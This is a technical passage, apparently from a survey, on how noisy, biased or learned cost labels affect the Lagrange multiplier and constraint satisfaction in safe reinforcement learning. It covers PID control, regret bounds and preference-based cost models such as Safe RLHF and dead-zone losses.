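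Still, there are good reasons to set the multiplier from measured cost. In 17 of 18 runs, the CA-MAMBA world model predicted less cost than the agents really incurred, and the shortfall was about a third in both tasks that Shmueli and Shperberg examined. A multiplier based on those predictions would allow too much real cost without any sign of a problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that when the cost critic's estimates also set the multiplier, their bias kept the agent from learning safe policies, so the method switched to the real cost of each episode.

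Updating λ with measured cost also enforces the true budget when the labels used to train the policy miss hazards at a fixed rate, because λ rises to offset the smaller penalty. λ grows without limit when those labels contain no information about the hazard or are negatively correlated with it.

The table lists the possible results, assuming episodes have equal length and the more dangerous action earns more reward. "Caution" means λ settles but the policy stays further below the budget than it needs to. "Silence" means the labelled cost meets the budget while the true cost exceeds it.

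| Error | Only in the multiplier's labels | Only in the policy's labels | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that leave some slack | Caution | Little effect | Caution |
| False alarms that leave no policy within the budget | Divergence, with safe behaviour | Little effect | Divergence, with safe behaviour |
| Some hazards missed, at a fixed rate | Silence | Little effect | Silence |
| All hazards missed | Silence | Divergence, with unsafe behaviour | Silence |
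| Dangerous action labelled as safer | Silence or divergence | Divergence, with unsafe behaviour | Silence, or divergence with unsafe behaviour |

In the last row, with a single source of labels, λ does not grow if the labelled rate of the dangerous action is within the budget, as with the blocked camera. If the rate is above the budget, λ diverges while the policy keeps choosing that action. Because λ can rise when behaviour is either very safe or very unsafe, an operator cannot tell from the curve alone which problem to fix.

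### Capping the multiplier

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) caps λ at 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), where ζ is the slack of a known safe policy and γ is the discount factor. Rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the cap is twice the largest possible difference in total reward between two policies, divided by the slack. Setting the cap above λ* is useful because Ding and colleagues' bound on constraint violations requires a penalty weight of at least 2λ*.

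For the robot with the safer quiet route, the same formula gives a cap of 2 × 0.2/0.04 = 10. At f = 5%, λ stops at 10 and the robot stays on the quiet route, with the labelled cost still above the budget. The cap prevents numerical problems, but it doesn't remove the false alarms or make the robot less cautious. The operator still gets a warning, provided they treat a multiplier stuck at its cap as a fault.

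A cap on the multiplier can be too low if the designer calculates it from the true slack. At f = 4% the bound on the multiplier is 143, so a cap of 10 could keep λ below the value needed to enforce the constraint in a task where the last gains in safety require giving up a lot of reward. The labelled cost would then stay above the budget even though some policy could meet it.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

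Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), below 1. Roy and colleagues use a softmax function, which is equivalent when there is one constraint. In their test with the impossible constraint, the softmax kept the normalised multiplier and the critic's error bounded.

But the constraint is still impossible to satisfy, and the underlying λ keeps rising. Someone who plots only the normalised weight will probably miss this, because the weight moves from 0.99 to 0.999 while λ rises from 99 to 999.

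The accumulated λ also delays recovery after the labels are corrected. With correct labels, the safer quiet route leaves 4 percentage points of slack, so λ can fall by at most 0.04η per round. At η = 1, λ takes about 2,450 rounds to fall from 100 to 2.2, and the robot avoids the corridor unnecessarily for nearly all of that time.

Roy and colleagues also kept the agent working by adding a constraint that it reach its goal in 99% of episodes. They used that constraint's multiplier to increase the weight on reward when necessary. The agent then satisfied all five original constraints and completed the task. If false alarms have made the cost constraint impossible to satisfy, such an addition could keep the robot delivering, but it would not bring the labelled cost within its limit.

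### Using a fixed penalty

A fixed penalty removes the dual update, so false alarms can't make the multiplier diverge. As with the penalty of 3 per labelled collision, false alarms then have little effect on the robot's choice of route. However, a fixed penalty doesn't enforce a budget, and without a rising λ to signal a problem, the operator has to notice that the logged cost is too high.

Someone must also choose the penalty. Roy and colleagues tried seven penalty values for each constraint. With two constraints, 2 of the 49 combinations satisfied every constraint and performed well, and with three constraints, none of the 343 did.

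Shmueli and Shperberg's results are more favourable. Besides the StarCraft battle, they trained a simulated running robot with a cost limit of 5. The dual update exceeded the limit by a factor of 3.6, whereas a multiplier fixed at 1 met it in all six runs with about the same reward. At a looser limit of 25, the same fixed multiplier was stricter than necessary and reduced the reward by 10% to 25%. Parity may be a sensible first guess after such rescaling, but it does not adjust for the limit.

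### Relaxing the budget during training

*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes that overly strict targets may have no solution, and that it is hard to know in advance how far to loosen them. Resilient constrained learning finds the amount during training. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, apply it to text classification and video denoising, not to reinforcement learning. The method raises the budget from d to d + u and charges (κ/2)u² for the increase. (They write β for κ.) The best choice is u = λ/κ, which changes the dual update to

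λ ← max(0, λ + η(labelled cost − d − λ/κ))

The extra term pulls λ back towards zero more strongly as λ grows. If the policy settles with a constant excess, λ settles at κ times that excess. Applied to the robot with the safer quiet route, the formula gives these true collision rates:

| κ | With correct labels | With f = 5% and m = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No relaxation | 5% | 1%, and λ diverges |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 1% |
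| 100 | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 6.2% |

With κ = 100, relaxation undoes part of the excess caution that the false alarms cause. But the same setting allows 7.2 collisions per hundred trips when the labels are correct, because the method loosens feasible constraints too. The operator cannot determine the right value of κ from the labels alone. The operator also has to check u, which shows how far the method has moved the budget, because λ now levels off as it would in a normal run.

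The augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a further penalty for violations, relaxes the budget by less. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) explains that for infeasible convex problems the method converges to the closest feasible problem, in which the constraints have moved only as far as necessary. At f = 5%, the robot's labelled budget would rise from 5% to 5.85%, the labelled rate of the quiet route. The robot would still take only that route, although the operator accepts a real collision rate of 5%, which would correspond to a labelled rate of 9.25%.

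None of these changes helps when the policy's cost labels miss the hazard entirely. In the two-action example, the unsafe action has a predicted cost of zero, so its penalty is zero whatever the multiplier. The agent therefore keeps choosing it under a cap, a normalised objective, a fixed penalty or a relaxed budget.

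## Does random label noise average out?

Random label noise with a mean of zero averages out as labels accumulate, but steady errors remain because they shift the average label. Each update to the multiplier λ uses only one small batch, so random noise can still affect it. λ can also swing widely even when every batch average is exact.

### Oscillation with perfect labels

The dual update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the budget, even while the cost is falling. λ peaks only when the cost gets back to the budget. The penalty is then at its strongest, so the cost keeps falling past the budget. Stooke and colleagues point out that this is integral control, in which a controller responds to accumulated error. In their plots, λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

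A simplified model of the delivery robot shows what determines the size of the swings. The two routes are equally attractive to the robot at λ = 2.5. Assume that each round changes the collision rate by −k(λ − 2.5), where k depends on how fast the policy learns, and changes λ by η times the collision rate's excess over the 5% budget. Both quantities then keep oscillating, like a pendulum without friction. If λ starts at 0, it ends up swinging between 0 and 5, while the collision rate swings by 2.5√(k/η) on either side of the budget. Each cycle takes 2π/√(kη) rounds.

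| Policy speed k | Multiplier step η | Range of the collision rate | Rounds per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2.5% to 7.5% | 628 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 3.75% to 6.25% | 314 |
| 0.0004 | 4 | 2.5% to 7.5% | 157 |

The model accounts for two experimental results that seem to conflict. Stooke and colleagues raised only the multiplier's step size, and the cost oscillations became faster and smaller. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) used the same step size for the policy and the multiplier, and raising it made the oscillations faster but no smaller.

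Real training usually damps the swings somewhat. In the analysis that Stooke and colleagues build on, this damping comes from curvature in the reward and cost functions. They still saw oscillation or a slow recovery from overshoot in most of the robot tasks they tried, all of which used exact costs.

### How noisy is one batch?

Suppose a batch contains N independent trips, each with probability q of a positive label. The labelled rate then has variance q(1 − q)/N. Its standard deviation relative to q is roughly 1/√(qN), so the relative noise depends on qN, the expected number of positive labels, rather than on N alone.

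| Trips per batch | Standard deviation at q = 5% | Standard deviation at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

With 100 trips per batch and correct labels, a robot exactly on its 5% budget appears over budget in 38% of batches and under budget in 44%. With a 1% budget, the noise is as large as the budget.

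Labels on single steps are rarely independent. Roy and colleagues estimate each constraint by averaging a yes-or-no cost over all the steps in a batch. If one collision lasts ten steps, or a whole episode takes place next to a hazard, the labels on those steps are correlated, so the number of episodes is a better guide to N than the number of steps. Spoor and colleagues updated λ after every 20,000 steps, which is only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps.

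Random label errors do not necessarily make the batch average noisier. Each label is still 0 or 1, so its variance depends only on the labelled rate q. When the true collision rate is at the budget, the labeller that misses 40% of collisions and raises false alarms on 2.1% of safe trips produces the correct labelled rate, so its batch averages vary exactly as much as those from correct labels. But the errors shrink an excess of 5 percentage points in the true collision rate to 2.9 points in the labelled rate, so the operator needs about three times as many trips to detect it equally well.

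### Why noise keeps λ above zero

When the constraint is slack, the correct multiplier λ is zero. Noise can push λ above zero but never below it, so the errors cannot cancel.

Take a fixed policy whose expected labelled cost is δ below the budget, and let ε be the noise in a batch, with mean zero and variance σ². The dual update is

λ′ = max(0, λ + η(ε − δ)) = λ + η(ε − δ) + r

where r is the amount that clipping at zero adds. Once λ has settled into its long-run pattern, its average no longer changes, so r must average ηδ. Clipping also occurs only when λ′ = 0, which means that rλ′ is always zero. Moving r to the left-hand side, squaring and averaging gives

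mean λ = ησ²/(2δ) − Var(r)/(2ηδ)

The long-run mean is therefore at most ησ²/(2δ). It comes close to this value when the slack is small compared with the noise, because clipping is then rare. For a fixed policy, the step size does not affect how good the approximation is, since it scales both terms equally. (The same argument gives a bound on waiting times in queueing theory, because a queue cannot be shorter than zero either.)

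Suppose the corridor has become quieter, and only 4 in 100 trips through it end in a collision. The robot can use it every time and still stay 1 percentage point below the limit. The operator updates λ after every 20 trips with η = 10. A batch without collisions lowers λ by 0.5, one collision leaves it unchanged, and two raise it by 0.5. The noise variance is 0.04 × 0.96/20 = 0.00192, so the formula gives a mean λ of 10 × 0.00192/0.02 = 0.96. The exact mean is 0.76, and λ is above zero more than half the time. The table repeats the calculation for other collision rates.

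| True collision rate | Slack | ησ²/(2δ) | Exact mean of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 points | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 4% | 1 point | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 4.5% | 0.5 points | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 4.9% | 0.1 points | 11.7 | 11.4 |

At λ = 0.76, the robot would give up 0.0076 of reward per trip to avoid one collision per hundred trips, although the budget does not require it to. This loss is small compared with the corridor's advantage of 0.2. The mean in the last row assumes that the policy never responds to λ. In training, a higher λ makes the robot more careful, which increases the slack and brings λ back down. λ would also need on the order of σ²/δ² rounds, or more than 2,000, to reach that mean. The bias therefore matters mainly when λ moves quickly or the policy operates very close to its budget.

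When the constraint binds and λ stays well above zero, clipping has no effect and the noise averages out. The noise still perturbs λ randomly in every round, so λ's oscillation does not die away completely, even with damping.

### Slower updates, PID control and smoothing

Larger batches reduce the bias only if η is not raised in proportion. Substituting σ² = q(1 − q)/N into the formula gives a bias of (η/N) · q(1 − q)/(2δ), which depends on η and N only through their ratio. An operator who makes the batches four times larger and also quadruples η, so that λ responds as quickly per trip as before, ends up with the same bias. Reducing the bias therefore means making λ respond more slowly. With η = 10, λ rises from 0 to 2.5 within 100 trips when the robot is 5 points over budget. With η = 1, the bias is a tenth as large, but the same rise takes 1,000 trips, and the robot stays over budget for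 longer.

PID control adds friction without slowing the multiplier down. Stooke and colleagues set

λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · accumulated excess + K_D · latest rise in cost)

The accumulated excess plays the same role as the ordinary dual update. The proportional term, with weight K_P, starts to fall as soon as the cost does, whereas the accumulated excess does not fall until the cost is back at the budget. The derivative term, with weight K_D, raises λ while the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still within the budget.

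The new proportional and derivative terms both make λ noisier. The proportional term adds each batch's noise directly to λ, with standard deviation K_Pσ. The derivative term compares two noisy averages and counts only increases, so under normally distributed noise it adds about 0.56K_Dσ to λ on average, even when the true cost is constant. If the constraint binds, the accumulated term settles at a lower value and offsets this average increase.

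For that reason, Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms. Spoor and colleagues use a running average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update. This reduces noise to about 16% of its original size, as averaging 39 batches would, but the information is on average 19 updates old. Smoothing the accumulated term would gain little, because adding up the batches already averages them. It would also add delay, which would make the oscillation grow.

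In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, a proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of K_I while rewards stayed high. A large K_I on its own also controlled the cost, but λ jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and the robot received less reward. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

Spoor and colleagues obtained less encouraging results with PID control. It kept the average final cost within the limit in 9 of their 16 combinations of task and cost limit, while the ordinary dual update did so in 12. Its worst result was a cost of 27.5 under a limit of 10. No rule was consistently best, and the best one sometimes changed when only the limit changed. But they tested a single PID setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that setting, a constant excess of 10 raises λ by 0.001 per update, and each run had 1,750 updates,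 so at least some of the violations probably occurred because the controller was too slow. Stooke and colleagues tuned their controller by hand and used K_P between 0.25 and 1 in their main comparisons.

Costs also varied widely between runs. On one running task with a cost limit of 25, PID control had an average cost of 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3 over ten runs. An average within the limit can include runs far above it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether operators should train with a stricter limit than they need, which would give up some reward for a margin against this variation.

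### Smoother responses and bounded costs

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different problem. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is 0 if the policy's average cost is below the budget and the largest allowed value if it is above. If the multiplier were set this way, a small amount of noise near the budget could move it from one extreme to the other. The ordinary dual update avoids this jump by changing the multiplier in small steps, but that also makes it react late.

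Their method, SDLA, calculates a new multiplier from each batch. Between zero and the maximum, λ satisfies

λ = β(c + m(λ) − d)

where m(λ) is a second average of the episode costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. The constant β, 0.1 in the main experiments, limits how strongly λ reacts. If every episode costs the same, then m = c and the penalty starts at half the budget. With a budget of 25, λ is 0 at a cost of 12, 0.5 at a cost of 15 and 2.5 at a cost of 25.

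Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with PPO-Lagrangian on two simulated robots with a cost limit of 25, using five runs per method:

| Robot and method | Updates with cost above the limit | Average overshoot | Average change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.008 |
| Ant, SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.087 |
| Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.012 |
| Walker2d, SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.115 |

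SDLA had far fewer violations even though its multiplier moved about ten times as much per update, so a steady λ is not a goal in itself. Part of the improvement comes from penalising costs early. SDLA finished at an average cost of 19.7 on Ant, well inside the limit, with almost the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian. A simpler variant that always starts the penalty at half the budget still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, so the adjustment to each batch also seems to contribute. The early penalty has a theoretical drawback, because SDLA settles on the best policy within the budget only if β has a particular value, and calculating that value requires the optimal multiplier.

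The cost function can also unbalance the updates. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to fly between obstacles, with a cost based on its distance from the nearest one. They tried an existing cost function that grows without limit as the simulated drone goes deeper into an obstacle but is almost zero once the drone is clear. One bad batch raised λ a lot and good batches hardly lowered it, so λ climbed throughout training. They replaced this function with one that levels off at 2 inside an obstacle and declines gradually outside. Although the budgets for the two functions corresponded to the same physical distance, λ settled at 2.29 with the new one.

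The resulting policy reached its goal in all 10,240 test flights and collided in 0.44% of them. A policy trained with the multiplier λ fixed at 4 collided in 99% of flights. The adaptive run began at λ = 8 and so applied a much stronger penalty early on, which makes the final value of λ a poor summary of training.

Yes-or-no labels are already bounded, so one wrong label can change λ by at most η/N. The steps are still unequal when the budget is small. At d = 5%, a batch can lower λ by at most 0.05η but raise it by up to 0.95η. This makes λ jumpy but does not bias the average, because the large increases are correspondingly rare. Learned harm scores without an upper limit could cause the same upward drift as the drone's original cost.

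### What the theorems guarantee

Theorists study noisy costs in problems small enough to list every state and action. The agent does not know the costs in advance, but each time it takes an action it observes a noisy cost whose mean is correct. They measure its performance over K episodes by its regret and its violation. The regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy within the budget, and the violation is the sum of J_C(π_k) − d over the policies π_k it uses.

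*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) proved that Lagrangian algorithms can keep both totals to about √K. The square root arises because averaging k observations leaves an error of around 1/√k in an estimated cost, and these errors add up to about 2√K over K episodes. Zero-mean noise therefore averages out in the sense that the average violation per episode shrinks with more episodes. Ignoring the other constants, 10,000 episodes would have a total violation of about 200, or 0.02 per episode, and four times as many episodes would halve that average.

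That result doesn't rule out violations in individual episodes, because a policy below the budget in one episode can offset a policy above it in another. Suppose the robot sends 75% of its trips through the original corridor on odd days and none on even days. Its collision rate alternates between 8% and 2%, which averages exactly 5%. The average reward equals that of the best permitted policy, so regret and violation are both zero even though the robot is 3 points over budget every other day.

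If the operator cares only about the total number of collisions, alternating is no worse than a steady 5%. It is a serious problem if the budget has to hold each day, or if the operator stops training on an odd day and deploys the latest policy. A bound that allows low-collision days to offset high-collision days applies only to a policy drawn at random from the whole of training.

### Bounds without cancellation

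The stricter measure sums only the positive excesses, max(0, J_C(π_k) − d), so the alternating robot's violation grows by 3 points every two days. Stooke and colleagues already scored their training runs this way. If this total grows more slowly than K, the share of episodes that exceed the budget by any fixed amount must shrink to zero.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* suggests that the ordinary method cannot meet this standard, and that this is a limitation of the method rather than of the proof. Simulations by Müller and colleagues in 2024 support this. On a random problem with five states and five actions, where reward and safety conflicted, the ordinary method kept violating the constraint throughout the simulation, although its average error shrank.

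Their remedy adds a term that pulls λ back towards zero in every round and a bonus for keeping the policy random. The pull has the same form as in resilient constrained learning and also allows a small violation, so they weaken it when they plan to train for longer. They prove that the cancellation-free violation grows no faster than about K^0.93. This was the first such guarantee for an efficient method that updates the policy and multiplier together, but ignoring constants, the bound on the average violation falls to a tenth only after about 200 trillion episodes. The method did much better in simulations, where they chose its settings by experiment instead of from the proof.

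*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) achieves a faster rate, about √K without cancellation, by using an augmented Lagrangian. When the algorithm chooses a new policy, the penalty includes that policy's own excess as well as the past excesses stored in λ, which damps the oscillation much as a proportional term does. However, the agent needs a policy that is certain to meet the constraint with some slack, and a lower bound on that slack. It has to follow that policy for an initial period, and each later update involves a harder optimisation problem. If false alarms have used up the slack in the labelled cost, the theorem no longer applies.

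The rewards may even change arbitrarily from episode to episode, as long as the cost noise remains random around a fixed mean. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove three results for this case, using algorithms that search among plausible policies:

| What the agent needs | Total violation without cancellation |
|---|---|
| Some policy meets the constraint | Grows more slowly than the number of episodes |
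| Some policy meets it with slack, but the agent does not know which | Stays below a constant |
| The agent knows such a policy and its cost | Zero in every episode, with high probability |

In the last case, the agent mixes the known safe policy with a more ambitious one. It sets the proportions by assuming the highest costs that are plausible given its data, and it shifts toward the ambitious policy as it collects more data.

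### When the costs are corrupted

These guarantees fail if the average observed cost can change arbitrarily between episodes. Mannor and colleagues showed in 2009 that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than K under such costs when regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the constraint on average.

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, found that the damage can grow gradually with the amount of corruption. They measure how far the average cost of each action in an episode is from a fixed reference, sum these distances over all actions and episodes, and choose the reference that minimizes the total. They do the same for rewards, and the larger of the two totals is the corruption, Γ. Their algorithm keeps both the regret and the cancellation-free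 violation to about √K + Γ. If Γ is given, the algorithm widens its margins of uncertainty to match. Otherwise, it runs several copies of itself with different guesses of Γ and learns which copy to follow.

Suppose a fogged camera hides every collision on 500 of the robot's 10,000 trips. With collision rates of 10% and 2% on its two routes, Γ is 500 × (0.10 + 0.02) = 60, which is less than √10,000 = 100. A temporary fault of this size adds no more to the bound than ordinary noise does. If the camera fogged up unpredictably on half of all trips, Γ would be 600 and would dominate the bound.

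Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) count only the corruption of the costs in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, so rewards may vary freely. They study bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. If the agent sees the cost of every action after each round, the bounds on violation and regret are again about √K + Γ. If it sees only the cost of the action it took, as the robot does, the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound becomes √K + Γ√K. For the fogged camera, the regret bound is about 6,100 over 10,000 trips, which guarantees very little about reward. When rewards are stable, as they are for this robot, the 2024 bound is more useful.

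### Random errors can still be biased

None of the results for zero-mean noise apply to biased labels, and random label flips cause bias except at the one hazard rate where false alarms and misses cancel. At any other rate, the labels stay wrong on average no matter how many trips the operator collects.

The theorems still hold for the labelled cost, so training reliably converges to the wrong limit. With the camera that misses 40% of collisions and raises no false alarms, the true collision rate ends up 3.3 percentage points over the budget. Over K trips, this hidden excess adds up to 0.033K, which exceeds √K after 900 trips. Beyond that point, more data reduces only the smaller of the two errors.

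The corruption bounds do not cover this case either, because Γ measures how much the labels change during training rather than how wrong they are. The labels that made the corridor look safer than the quiet route are wrong in the same way throughout training, so Γ is zero, and even an algorithm with the strictest of these guarantees would still send the robot into the corridor.

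## What goes wrong when scores rank hazards correctly but misjudge their level?

When nobody can write down a cost function, training often uses a cost model, a program that learns from human judgements to score each episode or answer. People usually find it easier to pick the worse of two episodes than to rate either one, so many cost models learn from comparisons. Such a model can rank every case correctly and still let a policy exceed its budget, because the dual update uses the average of the scores, not their order.

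### Comparisons leave the zero point open

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score C and assumes that

P(A is judged worse than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A one-point difference predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring item as worse 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Adding a constant b to every score changes none of these predictions, so no number of comparisons can reveal b.

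A constant error b in the scores changes the effective budget. Suppose the delivery robot's cost model correctly scores a trip with a collision 1 point higher than a trip without one. The right scores are 1 and 0. If the model gives 1.03 and 0.03 instead, the average score is the collision rate plus 0.03, so the effective budget drops from 5% to 2%. If it gives 0.95 and −0.05, the effective budget is 10% and the robot can send every trip through the corridor. More generally, if the score is a × cost + b, the ranking is perfect for any positive a, but the effective budget is (d − b)/a. This is the formula for fixed-rate errors, with b in place of f and a in place of 1 − f − m.

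The policy update, by contrast, does not need b, which cancels in the cost advantages. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) therefore trains a language model directly on comparisons of harmfulness, which depend only on score differences. The dual update needs the cost level, so the algorithm samples answers from the current model, asks people several times whether each one is safe, and converts the share u of "unsafe" replies into a cost of log(u/(1 − u)). If three of four replies are "unsafe", the cost is about 1.1. This method assumes that the probability of an "unsafe" reply is σ(cost). It also needs enough replies per answer, because the formula gives an infinite cost when everyone agrees. Collecting such replies during training is expensive, so in their experiments Du and colleagues either fixed λ in advance or took the cost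 level from an existing cost model.

### Anchoring zero with safety labels

That cost model came from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, the work that first combined constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their annotators compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm. For a pair in which A is the more harmful answer, the cost model minimises

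−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A · C(A)) − log σ(s_B · C(B))

where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. They have the same form as the first because each label amounts to a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and scores zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead, with an adjustable constant that sets how strict the limit is. This change matters because an average depends on the sizes of the scores, and the labels fix only their signs. Suppose that harmful answers score +4.5 and harmless ones −0.5. An average of zero then allows 10% of answers to be harmful. If harmful answers score +0.5 and harmless ones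 −4.5, the signs are still right, but the same average allows 90%.

The score's unit is also unsuited to a budget, because the score measures how clearly people recognise an answer as harmful rather than how severe the harm is. A score of 2 means that about 88% of judgements would place the answer on the harmful side of the boundary. A mild but obvious insult could therefore score higher than subtly dangerous medical advice.

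Safe RLHF still worked well in practice. After three rounds of training, people labelled 2.45% of the model's answers to test prompts as harmful, down from 53%. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds separated harmful from harmless answers with 86% accuracy and ranked pairs with 70% accuracy. But the experiment aimed to reduce harm rather than hold it at a stated rate, so it does not test whether the average score can enforce a budget. Dai and colleagues also collected new human labels and trained a new cost model in every round, which gave them repeated chances to correct the zero point.

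### When a few episodes carry most of the cost

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) identified a second bias, which remains after the labels have set the zero point of the scores. In many physical tasks, one accident leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle, for example, is more likely to be in a dangerous position afterwards. A few episodes therefore have extremely high costs, which makes the distribution of true costs heavy-tailed, while the scores from a Bradley–Terry model tend to be roughly symmetric. As a result, the model underestimates the cost of the worst episodes, and therefore the average cost.

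Suppose the budget is an average of 20 collisions per episode. In ten invented episodes, eight have 10 collisions each and two have 100, so the average is 28, which is over the budget. Annotators correctly label the eight episodes safe and the other two unsafe. If the cost model gives each safe episode −1 and each unsafe one +3.5, it ranks and classifies every episode correctly, but the average score is −0.1, so the policy appears to comply.

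Now suppose the two bad episodes had 30 collisions each. The true average would be 14, well within the budget, yet annotators who always pick the safer episode would give exactly the same comparisons and labels as before. No training method can tell the two situations apart from these data alone. (Comparisons contain some information about size if annotators make more mistakes on close calls, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.)

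The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is a dead zone, a gap of width δ above zero that unsafe episodes have to clear. For an unsafe episode, they replace the loss −log σ(C) with

−log σ(C − δ)

and they leave the loss for safe episodes unchanged. An unsafe episode now has to score well above δ, rather than well above zero, before the loss becomes small. The strength of the upward push on its score changes from σ(−C) to σ(δ − C). With δ = 1, the push at a score of 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.5, and at a score of 3 it becomes 2.5 times as strong. The relative increase is largest for the highest scores, which stretches the upper tail. In the ten-episode example, adding 1 to the unsafe scores raises the average to +0.1, and the policy no longer appears to comply.

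Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone gives every unsafe episode a higher score at every training step. This result is weaker than recovering the heavy tail, which is how they present it. The proof considers only the safety loss, and with small training steps its equations raise an unsafe score by at most δ. Such a shift raises the average but doesn't necessarily give the tail the right shape. It would also wrongly reject the policy whose bad episodes have 30 collisions. The dead zone adds information that the labels lack, so its success depends on choosing a suitable δ.

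### Similar accuracy, opposite failures

Li and colleagues compared four sources of cost on simulated navigation tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, push a box or press buttons without hitting obstacles. The sources were the simulator's true cost, their dead-zone model, a Bradley–Terry model with safety labels as in Safe RLHF, and RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). RLSF, from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), labels each step as safe or unsafe. Each learned model could use 20,000 queries, which the simulator answered from the true cost. In a separate test, Li and colleagues flipped some of the answers. The table gives averages over five runs. The limit on learned cost is zero for the dead-zone and Bradley–Terry models and equals the true budget for RLSF. Accuracy refers to classifying episodes as safe or unsafe.

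| Task and budget | Source of cost | Return | True cost | Learned cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | True cost | 23.5 | 20.7 | – | – |
| | Dead zone | 23.4 | 18.5 | 0.5 | 87% |
| | Bradley–Terry | 24.3 | 27.0 | 0.1 | 85% |
| | RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | 89.5 | 83% |
| Push, 35 | True cost | 4.8 | 36.2 | – | – |
| | Dead zone | 3.2 | 34.9 | −0.7 | 86% |
| | Bradley–Terry | 4.1 | 41.9 | 1.6 | 84% |
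| | RLSF | 1.1 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 80% |
| Button, 40 | True cost | 9.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| | Dead zone | 8.7 | 37.5 | −0.1 | 80% |
| | Bradley–Terry | 9.0 | 50.8 | −0.5 | 82% |
| | RLSF | −2.0 | 4.3 | 78.0 | 73% |

On Goal, the Bradley–Terry and RLSF models differ by only two percentage points in accuracy, but they fail in opposite directions. With the Bradley–Terry model, the learned cost settles almost exactly at its limit while the true cost is 35% over budget, so an operator who saw only the training log would not notice the violation. With RLSF, the robot uses less than half of its budget and earns a quarter of the available return. The learned cost stays at more than four times the limit, so an ordinary dual update would still be raising λ when training ended.

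A more accurate model can produce a worse policy. On Button, the Bradley–Terry model is the most accurate of the three, yet its policy exceeds the budget by 27%, while the policy trained with the slightly less accurate dead-zone model stays within it. Accuracy measures how many episodes fall on the wrong side of the threshold but not how far from it they are, and the budget depends on that distance.

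Li and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions. On all three tasks, the model with the smaller distance produced a policy whose cost was closer to the budget. This distance is more useful than accuracy, but calculating it requires the true costs, and it does not show whether a model errs towards caution or danger.

The Bradley–Terry model did better on three running tasks, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit. With a budget of 5, the policies trained with it had true costs of 5.6, 4.9 and 5.9. This fits the explanation that the model underestimates cost when one collision leads to more, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

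The dead-zone model has a different weakness on Push. The policy trained with it has nearly the same true cost as the policy trained on true costs, but gets a third less return. The model's cost level is about right, so its errors are probably in the cost differences between actions, which lead the robot to avoid the wrong things.

### How wide should the dead zone be?

Li and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with other values of δ:

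| δ | Goal: true cost (budget 20) | Goal: return | Goal: accuracy | Push: true cost (budget 35) | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 84% | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 85% | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 87% | 34.9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 88% | 30.9 | 3.0 |

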